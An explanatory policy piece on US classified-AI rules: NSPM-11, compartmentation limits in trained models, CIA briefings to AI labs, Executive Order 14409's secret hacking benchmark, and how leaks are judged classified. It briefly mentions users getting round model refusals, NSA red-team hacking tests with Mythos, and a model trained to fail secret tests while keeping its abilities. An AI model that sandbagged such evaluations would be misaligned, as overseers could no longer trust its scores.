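### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On June 5, Trump signed a directive on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, as far as the law allows. The policy also covers subcontractors, so a company couldn't avoid it by supplying its model through a firm like Palantir. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

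The rule would prevent a developer from shutting off a targeting system in the middle of a battle. It could also make ordinary safety updates harder. If OpenAI updated a classifier and the model began to refuse more requests, the Pentagon might say the company had degraded the system. The memorandum doesn't specify how much a model must change before a developer needs approval.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, calls the rule a ban on "kill switches". He argues that the memorandum settles who controls a system once the government has it, but not who decides what counts as acceptable use. He wants Congress to decide that, rather than the developer, the president or the courts. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability but doubts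 that everyone will trust this White House to carry it out.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Anthropic withdrew its newest models because of a Commerce Department export order. Some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency's red teams, which attack its own systems to find weaknesses, also lost access to Mythos because they had used it through Anthropic's early-access program.

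The public learned about the red teams' work partly through conflicting accounts of its results. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official told *The Economist*'s defense editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a controlled security test. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell how many systems Mythos got into or how much help it had.

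The memorandum contains several other measures that affect who can see or work on classified AI:

- **Model exchanges.** Agencies had 120 days to begin sharing AI models and data across "multiple enclaves", or separate secure networks, for tasks they have in common.
- **Vetting.** The government's offer to help vet AI companies' staff is part of wider partnerships, which may also include joint security tests and intelligence about threats.
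- **Outside experts.** The government must start setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government, much like the reserve corps that LawAI proposed.
- **A classified annex.** The White House was due to issue secret instructions on sensitive issues within 90 days, by September 3.

Because the annex is classified, the public can't tell how it affects the published rules. An AI company may not be able to tell either, unless the government lets its cleared staff read the relevant parts.

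### Need-to-know inside a model

An AI model can't reliably restrict what it learned in training to users with the right permissions, the way a document system can check permissions before it opens a file. Training spreads information across billions of numbers, and nobody can mark some of them as belonging to one compartment. Anyone who can question the model may be able to get that information out, even without access to the compartment it came from.

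TAMARACK, the invented system that recognizes voices in intercepted calls, has 40 people in its most restricted sub-compartment. Of these, 18 know only how accurate it is, 15 know only which phone networks it covers, and seven know both. If the agency trained an assistant on all of TAMARACK's files and gave it to those 40 people, the 33 who know only one of these facts could ask it for the other, which they aren't supposed to know. If the agency gave the assistant to everyone with a Top Secret clearance, 10,000 people could learn both.

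The agency could train the assistant to refuse such questions, but people often find ways around refusals. It could instead train a separate model for each combination of compartments someone might have access to. Ten compartments have 1,023 possible combinations. Many would have no users, but training and updating even a few dozen models would be expensive.

Agencies can avoid much of the problem with retrieval, in which the model looks up secrets when it needs them instead of learning them in training. It works in four steps:

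1. Staff put classified documents into secure, searchable libraries.
2. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches only the libraries she is allowed to use.
3. The system gives the relevant passages to the model along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, and the system can then erase the session.

If one of the 18 TAMARACK engineers asked which phone networks the system covered, the search would find nothing, so the model would have no secret to reveal. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives German the example of an Iraq analyst who has no reason to read spies' reports on Chinese military technology. If every analyst's AI assistant contained all of an agency's secrets, he says, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond has a commercial interest in the argument because his company sells software for retrieval systems, but training a model on secrets does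 create this problem.

If someone puts a document in the wrong library, a retrieval system will show it to the wrong people. The system may also combine several unclassified facts into a classified answer, such as a list of every base that uses a certain AI tool. Checking permissions for each document separately wouldn't catch this, so the analyst would have to notice that the answer is classified and mark it correctly.

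Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls the broader problem "kind of a Catch-22". A model can't do its job with too little information, but giving it more can mean giving it too much. For example, a retrieval system that follows access rules can't alert an Iraq analyst to a report in a China compartment that explains something puzzling in her own files.

### Plans to train models on classified data

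Despite these risks, the Pentagon has discussed letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarizes a March *MIT Technology Review* report that cited a defense official. Until then, AI companies' language models on classified networks could process classified information but not be trained on it.

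Training would take place in data centers accredited for classified work, using a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Officials planned to test the models first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

Training a model on thousands of battlefield assessments might teach it to recognize a pattern that no single report describes. But its weights could then contain surveillance reports and other intelligence, so the Pentagon would probably have to classify the weights. The developer's uncleared safety researchers couldn't examine the new version, even if they had built and tested the original.

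The restrictions would matter more if agencies put such a model on the exchanges that Memorandum 11 calls for. A model trained on data from several compartments could carry their secrets to every network that received a copy. Agencies could limit the model to people with access to all of those compartments, but it might then have very few users.

It isn't clear whether this training has begun. In September, Vincent reported on military-tuned models, but a company can tune a model for military work using only unclassified material.

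### CIA briefings for AI companies

The government also shares classified information with AI companies. On December 8, 2026, *The Washington Post*'s Warren Strobel reported that the CIA was sharing some top-secret intelligence and analysis with leading American AI companies to help them stay ahead of China. The *Post* relied on one current and two former US officials, according to *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026).

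Those officials said a new CIA unit tells the companies where China's AI work is advancing or struggling and which American technologies Chinese spies are targeting. Two of the officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients. The *Post* couldn't confirm which companies took part or how detailed the briefings were.

The Information describes past briefings in a secured room at NSA headquarters, where officials gave Google, Microsoft and Intel top-secret intelligence about foreign cyberattacks. This helped the companies defend themselves. Information about a Chinese competitor's difficulties could also help an American company decide what to build.

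The CIA's briefings to AI companies may conflict with a long-standing American policy. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that President Obama banned collecting intelligence to give American companies a commercial advantage, and that President Biden repeated the ban in a 2022 order on electronic surveillance. The CIA declined to say how the briefings fit with Biden's order. The government could argue that it collects the intelligence for national security and that any commercial benefit is incidental. China's foreign ministry responded by accusing US intelligence agencies of stealing trade secrets.

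Under the ordinary rules, only employees with Top Secret clearances could attend such briefings, and they couldn't repeat what they heard to uncleared colleagues, though they could act on it. If an executive learned that a Chinese lab had spent a year on a training method that didn't work, she could cancel a similar project at her own company, but she couldn't tell the researchers why.

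## Who learns how the government rates a new model?

The voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, rely on a classified test of hacking ability. Officials could therefore conclude that a model is dangerously good at hacking but be unable to tell most of the engineers who built it how they reached that conclusion.

### What the order provides

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three agencies 60 days to build a secret test and design a voluntary process for using it. The agencies were the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

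Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The agencies must also set a threshold, and a model that reaches it can become a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a think tank's response, researcher Theo Bearman says he wants officials to consider biological, chemical and nuclear dangers too.

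The NSA's director decides which models are covered. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but doesn't have to follow their advice. The wording seems to let the director also set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official would then both write the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

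The agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't define this phrase, so officials could share a full report, a single number or nothing. It also doesn't require them to explain what they decide to share.

Under the voluntary process in Section 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". These are organizations that get the model early, such as a utility that wants to find and fix flaws in its own systems. The developer and the government choose the partners together, but the order gives no selection criteria.

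The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. If the partners had the model to themselves for three weeks, the public would get it after 51 days. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government access at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). The cut from 90 days to 30 is smaller than it looks because the two periods end at different points.

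Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 can be read as authority for mandatory licensing. The White House added that clause after the draft, according to Just Security. The clause limits only Section 3, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so it didn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic's models ten days later. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer couldn't use it to sue over a wrong score.

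### Tracing the threshold, the score and the reasons

Suppose Alder, the fictional company whose model JUNIPER can take over pump controllers, submits a new version. The NSA tests it, and the director decides that it is covered. Table entries marked "order" are based on the order's text. The other entries are inferences, mostly from the general rules on classified information.

| Who | The threshold | JUNIPER's score | The reasons for the decision |
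|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who build the benchmark | Yes (order) | Yes (order) | Probably |
| Other agency staff | Only with a clearance and a need-to-know | Only with a clearance and a need-to-know | Only with a clearance and a need-to-know |
| Alder's cleared staff | Perhaps | If officials find it "appropriate" (order) | Perhaps, if the assessment includes them |
| Alder's uncleared developers | Probably not | Only if officials release it in unclassified form | Only if officials release them in unclassified form |
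| Trusted partners | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Other AI companies | Perhaps, if they take part too | Probably not | Probably not |
| The public | No right to know (order) | No right to know (order) | No right to know (order) |

The government can classify its own assessment but not Alder's tests. If Alder's engineers find that JUNIPER can break into 70 of 100 practice networks, they can discuss this with anyone in the company, but they may not be able to learn whether the NSA considers 70 too many.

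Alder's head of security, who has a clearance, might read the NSA's assessment and then ask the engineers to make JUNIPER worse at hacking. She couldn't tell them which classified task had worried the NSA, so they might spend a month weakening the wrong skill. Clearing more engineers could take months, and foreign researchers can't get a clearance. The order doesn't give a classification level, so a company can't tell from it whether a Secret clearance would be enough.

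A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, notes that most lab employees have no clearance and calls it "egregious" to classify the details of a voluntary system. Officials could partly solve this problem by writing an unclassified summary for each developer, which the order allows but doesn't require.

Even a plain yes or no reveals something about the threshold. If the NSA didn't cover an older version of JUNIPER that broke into 55 practice networks but covers the one that breaks into 70, Alder can guess that the threshold is somewhere in between. The more Alder's test differs from the NSA's, the less reliable that guess is. A large developer that submits many models could still work out roughly where the threshold is, while a startup with its first model would have no idea.

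Trusted partners can also infer from an invitation that a model probably passed the threshold, because the process exists to give them covered models early. They can't tell from the invitation how far the model exceeded the threshold, or which of their own systems the model could break into.

### The unpublished framework

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, the document that describes how the voluntary process works. Policymakers therefore expected to see the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete. Speaking of such documents in general, the official added that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

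The next day, three sources said the White House didn't plan to publish the framework and would give details only to companies taking part in the process (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Officials went over it that day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

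People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and fewer employees have access.
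- Officials from several offices take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This would make the test more realistic, but it would leave less time to fix any problems the government found.

The exclusion of open models isn't in the order itself, and it may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies they were considering adding open models later. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing. Neither reason is very convincing for withholding the whole document, since an official had already suggested that it was unclassified and agencies often publish rules that they later revise.

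Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework and argued that a final agency decision of this kind is a public record.

The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On September 29, the administration announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Two weeks later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from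 sharing models with foreign governments.

### The halt to public test reports

Before the order, the government's main tester of AI models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department that published many of its findings. CAISI had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as recently as May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

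About a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the *Journal*'s account, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and share the results inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

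White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies. She did not explain the pause or say when it would end in that statement.

The pause was partial or temporary. NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the *Journal*'s report. It also lists a joint exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute, new guidance on testing models and responding to incidents, and a publication on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The newest items appear under a changed acronym, CAISSI.

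Both GLM models are Chinese, and the center could study GLM-5.2 without the developer's permission because its weights were public. Reports on such models don't reveal an American company's trade secrets or the result of a confidential review. The center may have resumed publishing only on models for which secrecy mattered least, although officials don't appear to have announced such a policy.

### GPT-5.6 and the reported rejections

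The government was influencing releases before the framework existed. On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first offer its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The general release came on July 9, after the administration approved it.

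Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that such requests are voluntary in name only. OpenAI received its request two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says more mildly that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

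OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since a 13-day delay is short and a limited release can reveal problems early. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that officials can do this without public rules or a court's review. For example, they could secretly accept one political party as a trusted partner before an election and reject the other.

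In December, VandeHei reported in Axios that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The article compares this to a secret regulatory regime. It doesn't name the models or their developers, give dates or reasons, or attribute the claim to a named source. VandeHei nonetheless thought the government's approach seemed smart.

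It isn't clear what "rejected" means, because Section 3 gives the NSA's director no power to forbid a release. A company might have shelved a model after a bad review, added safeguards and tried again, or released it only to partners. Officials might also have threatened to use another law. The report doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, which imply very different degrees of government power.

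The NSA's December 8 denial (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*) responded to reports about the cryptography pause, so it doesn't settle whether officials rejected any models.

### Why keep the benchmark secret?

A hacking benchmark can reveal what its authors know. If the NSA tests whether a model can exploit a certain flaw, a foreign spy who reads the test will learn that the NSA knows about the flaw. The spy could also look for attacks the test leaves out. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but accepts that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

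Keeping the tasks secret can also make the test harder to cheat on. A developer that had seen the tasks could train its model to fail them while staying good at similar attacks. If the tasks were online, a model might learn the answers during training, which would make its score misleading even if nobody meant to cheat.

Brianna Rosen, a researcher at the think tank that published Rosen and O'Brien, welcomed the classified benchmark as part of a more systematic approach to AI security. She also thought the government would need to balance secrecy against transparency and congressional oversight to build confidence in it.

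These arguments are strongest for the test's tasks. They are weaker for the threshold, because the government can publish it without revealing the tasks. They hardly apply to how long a review takes or how to challenge one.

### What critics want published

Hickok's main objection is that an intelligence agency will judge the most powerful AI models and nobody outside the agency can check its work. She expects companies to learn how their own models score. But small AI companies, academic researchers and journalists will have no way to know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Many of the people who defend hospitals and power grids from hackers won't know either. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or sets car safety rules, it publishes at least some criteria and leaves records that courts or outside experts can examine.

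In the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the institute, argues that because the government publishes neither the framework nor its evaluations, outsiders can't tell whether the benchmarks are any good. A company could truthfully announce that its model had completed a government review, and customers wouldn't know how demanding the review was.

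De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and keep some technical details secret. She uses export control as a precedent. For decades, the government published limits for products such as encryption software and computer chips but kept its methods of assessing them classified. A company could tell whether the rules applied by comparing its encryption key's length in bits with the published limit.

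Hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of an encryption key, so De Mooy proposes publishing a simple screen, so developers know when to expect a review, and keeping the detailed tests secret. The screen could list worrying abilities, such as automating cyberattacks, or be based on the amount of computation used in training.

An earlier federal rule used a limit of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵, a tenth as many. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, but De Mooy acknowledges that it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose Alder trained JUNIPER with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American limit, and then used a little extra training to make it highly capable at hacking. JUNIPER would pass the screen, while a much less dangerous model trained with twice as much computation would need a review. De Mooy therefore wants officials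 to also test models for dangerous abilities and check for later changes.

She also wants rules for the review. If the review passes its time limit, the developer should be free to release the model unless the government cites a specific law that allows it to continue the restriction. The developer should get a written explanation of any decision, with only narrow redactions for national security, and be able to appeal the decision to another government authority. The government should also publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organizations had early access by August, under criteria that were not public.

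De Mooy proposes publishing yearly unclassified statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. An entry might be "12 models reviewed, average 19 days, two released with conditions, one restricted." This would reveal nothing about the tests, and it could confirm or contradict VandeHei's report. But so few companies build frontier models that readers might guess which model had been restricted. De Mooy would accept that risk because she already wants the government to announce restrictions promptly.

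The Federation of American Scientists suggests a narrower change. Research centers that already do secure work for the Pentagon, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the benchmark and the models' results. Developers wouldn't pay them, and the government would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The change would let more experts look for errors in the benchmark without making it public, but it wouldn't help an uncleared engineer understand her own model's score.

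Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wants Congress to put a predictable process into law. He said a voluntary framework for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, TechCentral.ie reported.

Officials don't appear to have publicly answered De Mooy's five questions. The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its decision to keep the framework private.

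## Why is it often unclear whether leaked information was classified?

A leak usually reveals information without the classification guide or the internal decisions that determined its status. The people who have those records may disagree about what they mean, or may not be allowed to discuss them. The status can also change, so a fact might be unclassified when someone writes it down, Secret when it leaks and unclassified again a year later.

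### Markings, new findings and compilations

Markings are evidence that information is classified, but not proof, because people sometimes leave them off or apply them wrongly. The LARKSPUR sentence about netting would still be Secret in a leaked photo with every marking cropped out. An employee who reuses an old template can also mark a page SECRET when it contains no classified information.

Some information leaks before anyone with authority has reviewed it. Suppose a LARKSPUR engineer discovers that the software mistakes school buses for missile launchers, and the classification guide doesn't cover this. She must protect the finding while the Air Force takes up to 30 days to decide whether to classify it. If a colleague tells a reporter on day 12, he has broken the rule to protect it, but the finding isn't classified yet, and the Air Force could still classify it on day 20.

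An agency can classify information after a member of the public has asked for it, as long as nobody has officially released it. The order requires a senior official to take part in or direct the decision, which must be made separately for each document. A reporter who requests an unclassified test result in March might learn in May that it has since been classified Secret.

It is even harder to tell whether a compilation was classified. A table of ten Air Force bases that use a certain AI tool can be Secret even if each entry is unclassified. If a reporter publishes such a table, she may have got it from a leaker or built it herself from job advertisements and contract notices. A table she built herself isn't classified, even if it is identical to the Secret one, because the government neither produced nor controls it. Readers can't tell where her table came from, and the Air Force is unlikely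 to help them, because confirming that the table is accurate would reveal the secret.

### When agencies disagree

Two agencies can learn the same fact in different ways and classify it differently. Suppose the Commerce Department's AI testers download a Chinese model and find that it writes excellent malware, while the NSA learns the same thing from an intercepted call. The testers' finding may be unclassified and the NSA's Top Secret. If the sentence "the model writes excellent malware" leaks without a source, the agencies could disagree about whether it was classified, and each could be right about its own finding.

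Hillary Clinton used a private email server while secretary of state, and government agencies later disagreed about whether some of her emails contained classified information. In 2015 the State Department disputed a finding by the intelligence agencies' inspector general that two of the emails contained Top Secret information. In January 2016 the department agreed to withhold 22 emails as Top Secret at the intelligence agencies' request. None was marked classified when it was sent, and the department said it would look separately at whether the information had been classified at the time.

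The agency that originated the information normally decides whether it is classified. If the director of ISOO, the oversight office at the National Archives, finds that an agency classified something in violation of the executive order on classification, the director can require the agency to declassify it. The agency can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified until the president decides.

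### Declassification without a record

The official who classified something can declassify it while still in the same job. That official's successor can also declassify it, as can either one's supervisor, if the supervisor has classification authority, or someone with written authority to declassify. The director of national intelligence can also declassify information about intelligence sources, methods and activities after consulting the agency it came from.

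Officials who declassify information are supposed to document it. Pentagon policy requires declassification markings and the name of whoever authorized the change, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog. But a senior official may say after a leak that they had already declassified the information, and outsiders may have no way to check.

Even a president's public announcement can leave it unclear whether information is still classified. In October 2020 President Trump tweeted that he had authorized the "total Declassification" of documents about the Russia investigation. When journalists cited his tweets in court to obtain records, his chief of staff, Mark Meadows, told the judge that they weren't declassification orders. In another case that year, a federal appeals court held that even a president must follow established procedures to declassify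 information. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the question.

### After the information is public

Under the Obama administration's order, classified information isn't automatically declassified when "identical or similar information" is leaked. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables online in 2010, the White House reminded federal employees that the cables were still classified and shouldn't be read on unclassified government computers.

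The rule exists because a foreign government that reads a leak can't be sure it is accurate, but may become sure if officials discuss it freely. The rule also keeps the people who know most about a leaked AI program from publicly correcting mistakes in the coverage. If an official denies the false parts of a story, the denial hints that the rest is true.

Agencies can even refuse to say whether a record exists, if its existence is itself classified. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records about the CIA's efforts to suppress press coverage of the operation, the agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any.

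Suppose a reporter asks the invented intelligence agency for the accuracy figures of TAMARACK, its voice-recognition system. Saying "those are classified" would confirm that TAMARACK exists, so the agency has to refuse to confirm or deny it. It also has to give the same answer to some questions about programs that don't exist, because otherwise a refusal would confirm that a program is real. The public can't infer much from the refusal, except that the agency thinks an answer would reveal something.

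### How a classification review works

After a leak, the agency concerned may review whether the information was classified. The procedure varies, but a reviewer generally has to:

1. compare the leaked text with internal documents to find out where it came from;
2. check those documents against the classification guide in force at the time;
3. ask the responsible official whether the information had already been declassified or officially released;
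4. consult other agencies whose information may be involved;
5. decide what the status should be now, which may be different.

If an agency wants a criminal investigation of a leak, the Justice Department has traditionally asked it eleven standard questions, including whether the information was properly classified, whether the leaked version is accurate and how many people had official access to it. An agency may prefer not to pursue the case because a trial could confirm the leaked information and reveal more.

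The reviewer often knows things that the leaker didn't. An engineer might tell a reporter that LARKSPUR finds 61 percent of trucks in haze, thinking this harmless because the vendor advertises that it "works in most weather". The guide makes detection rates Confidential, so a review would find that the figure was classified. But if the vendor had shown the same figure at a trade fair with the Air Force's approval, a review might find it unclassified, even though everyone on the program had treated it as a secret.

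The third and fifth steps also concern different dates, and people often confuse the answers. In July 2016 the FBI's director, James Comey, said that 110 of the emails Clinton had returned to the State Department contained information that was classified when they were sent or received. Reviewers classified about 2,000 others as Confidential only later. Counting every email now marked as classified would give a total almost twenty times the number that contained classified information at the time.

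Later reviews aren't necessarily more accurate. A reviewer may see danger in hindsight that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or may be reluctant to admit that a colleague overclassified something. A reviewer may also find less danger than there was at first. An attack plan, for example, is much less sensitive once the attack is over.

### What the Espionage Act protects

Prosecutors can often avoid the question of whether leaked information was classified. Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, decades before a president first set up a classification system by executive order. Its main provisions protect information "relating to the national defense", usually called national defense information, and don't mention classification levels.

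In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly, to cover the armed forces and related preparations. Lower courts have narrowed the term, so prosecutors generally have to show that the government held the information closely. Some courts also require them to show that its disclosure could harm the United States or help a foreign country. In 1945 an appeals court threw out the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, because he had compiled them from sources anyone could lawfully consult.

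A classification marking such as Secret is still useful evidence that the government was guarding the information and that the defendant knew it was sensitive. But a jury could find that an unmarked, unreviewed note about tomorrow's bombing targets is national defense information, or that a statistic marked Confidential isn't, because the same number appears in a sales brochure.

Other laws do depend on classification.

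| Law | What it forbids | Must the information be classified? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. § 793 | Willfully giving national defense information to someone not entitled to it, or unlawfully keeping it | No |
| Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. § 794 | Giving national defense information to a foreign government to harm the United States or help that government | No |
| 18 U.S.C. § 798 | Disclosing secrets about codes and intercepted communications | Yes |
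| 50 U.S.C. § 783 | A federal employee giving secrets to a foreign government's agent | Yes |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1924 | Removing documents without authority and intending to keep them in an unauthorized place | Yes |
| Intelligence Identities Protection Act | Exposing covert agents | Yes, the agent's identity must be classified |
| Atomic Energy Act | Disclosing Restricted Data to harm the United States, or with reason to believe it will | No, it is secret by law |

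If a member of the TAMARACK team leaked the system's accuracy figure, prosecutors could use § 798, because the system works on intercepted calls. They would have to prove that the figure was classified, but probably not that it was classified properly, since an appeals court held in *United States v. Boyce* (1979) that this was irrelevant under that section. For a leak about LARKSPUR, which looks at trucks, they would more likely use § 793.

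The distinction mattered in the 2023 case against Donald Trump over documents kept at his Florida home. Trump had said that a president could declassify documents "even by thinking about it". Prosecutors charged him under § 793, so they didn't have to prove that the documents were still classified. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 because of how the special counsel had been appointed, and no jury considered Trump's argument.

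### The March 2025 Signal chat

On March 15, 2025, American forces attacked the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. About two hours earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had described the coming strikes in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The chat had 19 members, including the vice president, the secretary of state and, by mistake, the editor-in-chief of *The Atlantic*.

After the magazine revealed the chat on March 24, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard and CIA Director John Ratcliffe told senators that it had contained no classified information. But they did not agree to show them the messages, according to NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard and John Ratcliffe Skirt Democrats’ Questions*. *The Atlantic* then published the transcript. Less than two hours later, both officials stood by their position before a House committee, according to The Record's *Intel chiefs again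 say they did not share classified info* (2025).

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) published its evaluation that December. Its investigators couldn't get Hegseth's phone, and the Pentagon's own copy of the chat lacked the strike messages because they had been automatically deleted. So the investigators compared the magazine's transcript with emails from Central Command, which ran the operation.

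The email that most closely matched Hegseth's chat message was sent the night before the attack. Its banner read SECRET//NOFORN, meaning Secret and not releasable to foreign nationals, but its individual paragraphs were unmarked, so investigators treated the whole email as Secret. Some details of the aircraft and their schedule appeared in both the email and the chat message, as did the phrase "We are currently clean on OPSEC" (operational security). A later Central Command email gave slightly different times, so investigators could tell which email Hegseth had used.

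| Hegseth's account | What the inspector general found |
|---|---|
| "Nobody was texting war plans" | The message gave aircraft types, launch times and strike times two to four hours before the strikes |
| The details were "non-specific" and general | Some of them matched the Secret email, and Central Command's guide makes the movement of aircraft in operations Secret |
| He could decide by himself that they weren't classified | He had that authority, and only the president could overrule him |
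| Nothing in the message would endanger troops or the mission | The message created a risk to pilots and to the mission, although no harm followed |

Hegseth declined an interview but sent a written statement in July, four months after the strikes, saying that the details were "either not classified, or that I could safely declassify". If the details had never been classified, Central Command's marking was wrong or covered too much, but if he declassified them, they were Secret until he did so.

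A Central Command official told investigators in April that the emails were still classified and that, as far as the official knew, nobody had asked to declassify them. The command sometimes declassifies details after an operation, but not usually before. The inspector general also noted that officials must mark information as declassified before anyone handles it as unclassified, and that the rules describe four processes for declassifying it. An official who decides alone to declassify information and then sends it over Signal doesn't obviously follow any of the four.

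Even so, the inspector general accepted that Hegseth could decide the right classification level for any Pentagon information he communicated. The evaluation describes what he sent as sensitive, nonpublic information that "he determined did not require classification", but doesn't say whether the inspector general agreed.

The inspector general found that Hegseth had broken Pentagon rules against using a personal phone and an unapproved app for nonpublic information, and that he and his office had failed to preserve the messages as the law requires. The review did not find that the message was classified when he sent it, but it also did not find that no classified information was shared. The Pentagon's chief spokesperson still called it a "TOTAL exoneration" that proved no classified information was shared, according to Fox News' *Pentagon defends Secretary Pete Hegseth over ‘endangered mission’*.

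Hegseth sent the schedule at 11:44, before an observer could see the first jets take off at 12:15. This weakens his best argument, which is that he mentioned only actions that any observer in the area could see. The inspector general concluded that, with advance warning, the Houthis might have moved people and equipment or countered the attack.

When officials published the evaluation almost nine months after the strikes, they blacked out the lines of the email that matched Hegseth's message, but printed the message in full and marked it unclassified. The government was apparently still protecting the email's wording, though his message closely paraphrased it.

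The inspector general did not assess whether anyone had committed a crime. Strike times could be national defense information even if Hegseth had validly declassified them. But under the main part of § 793, a prosecutor would have to prove that he willfully gave them to someone not entitled to receive them, and he apparently didn't know that a journalist was in the chat.

### Senator Warner's remark about Mythos

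Senator Mark Warner claimed at an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems." He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

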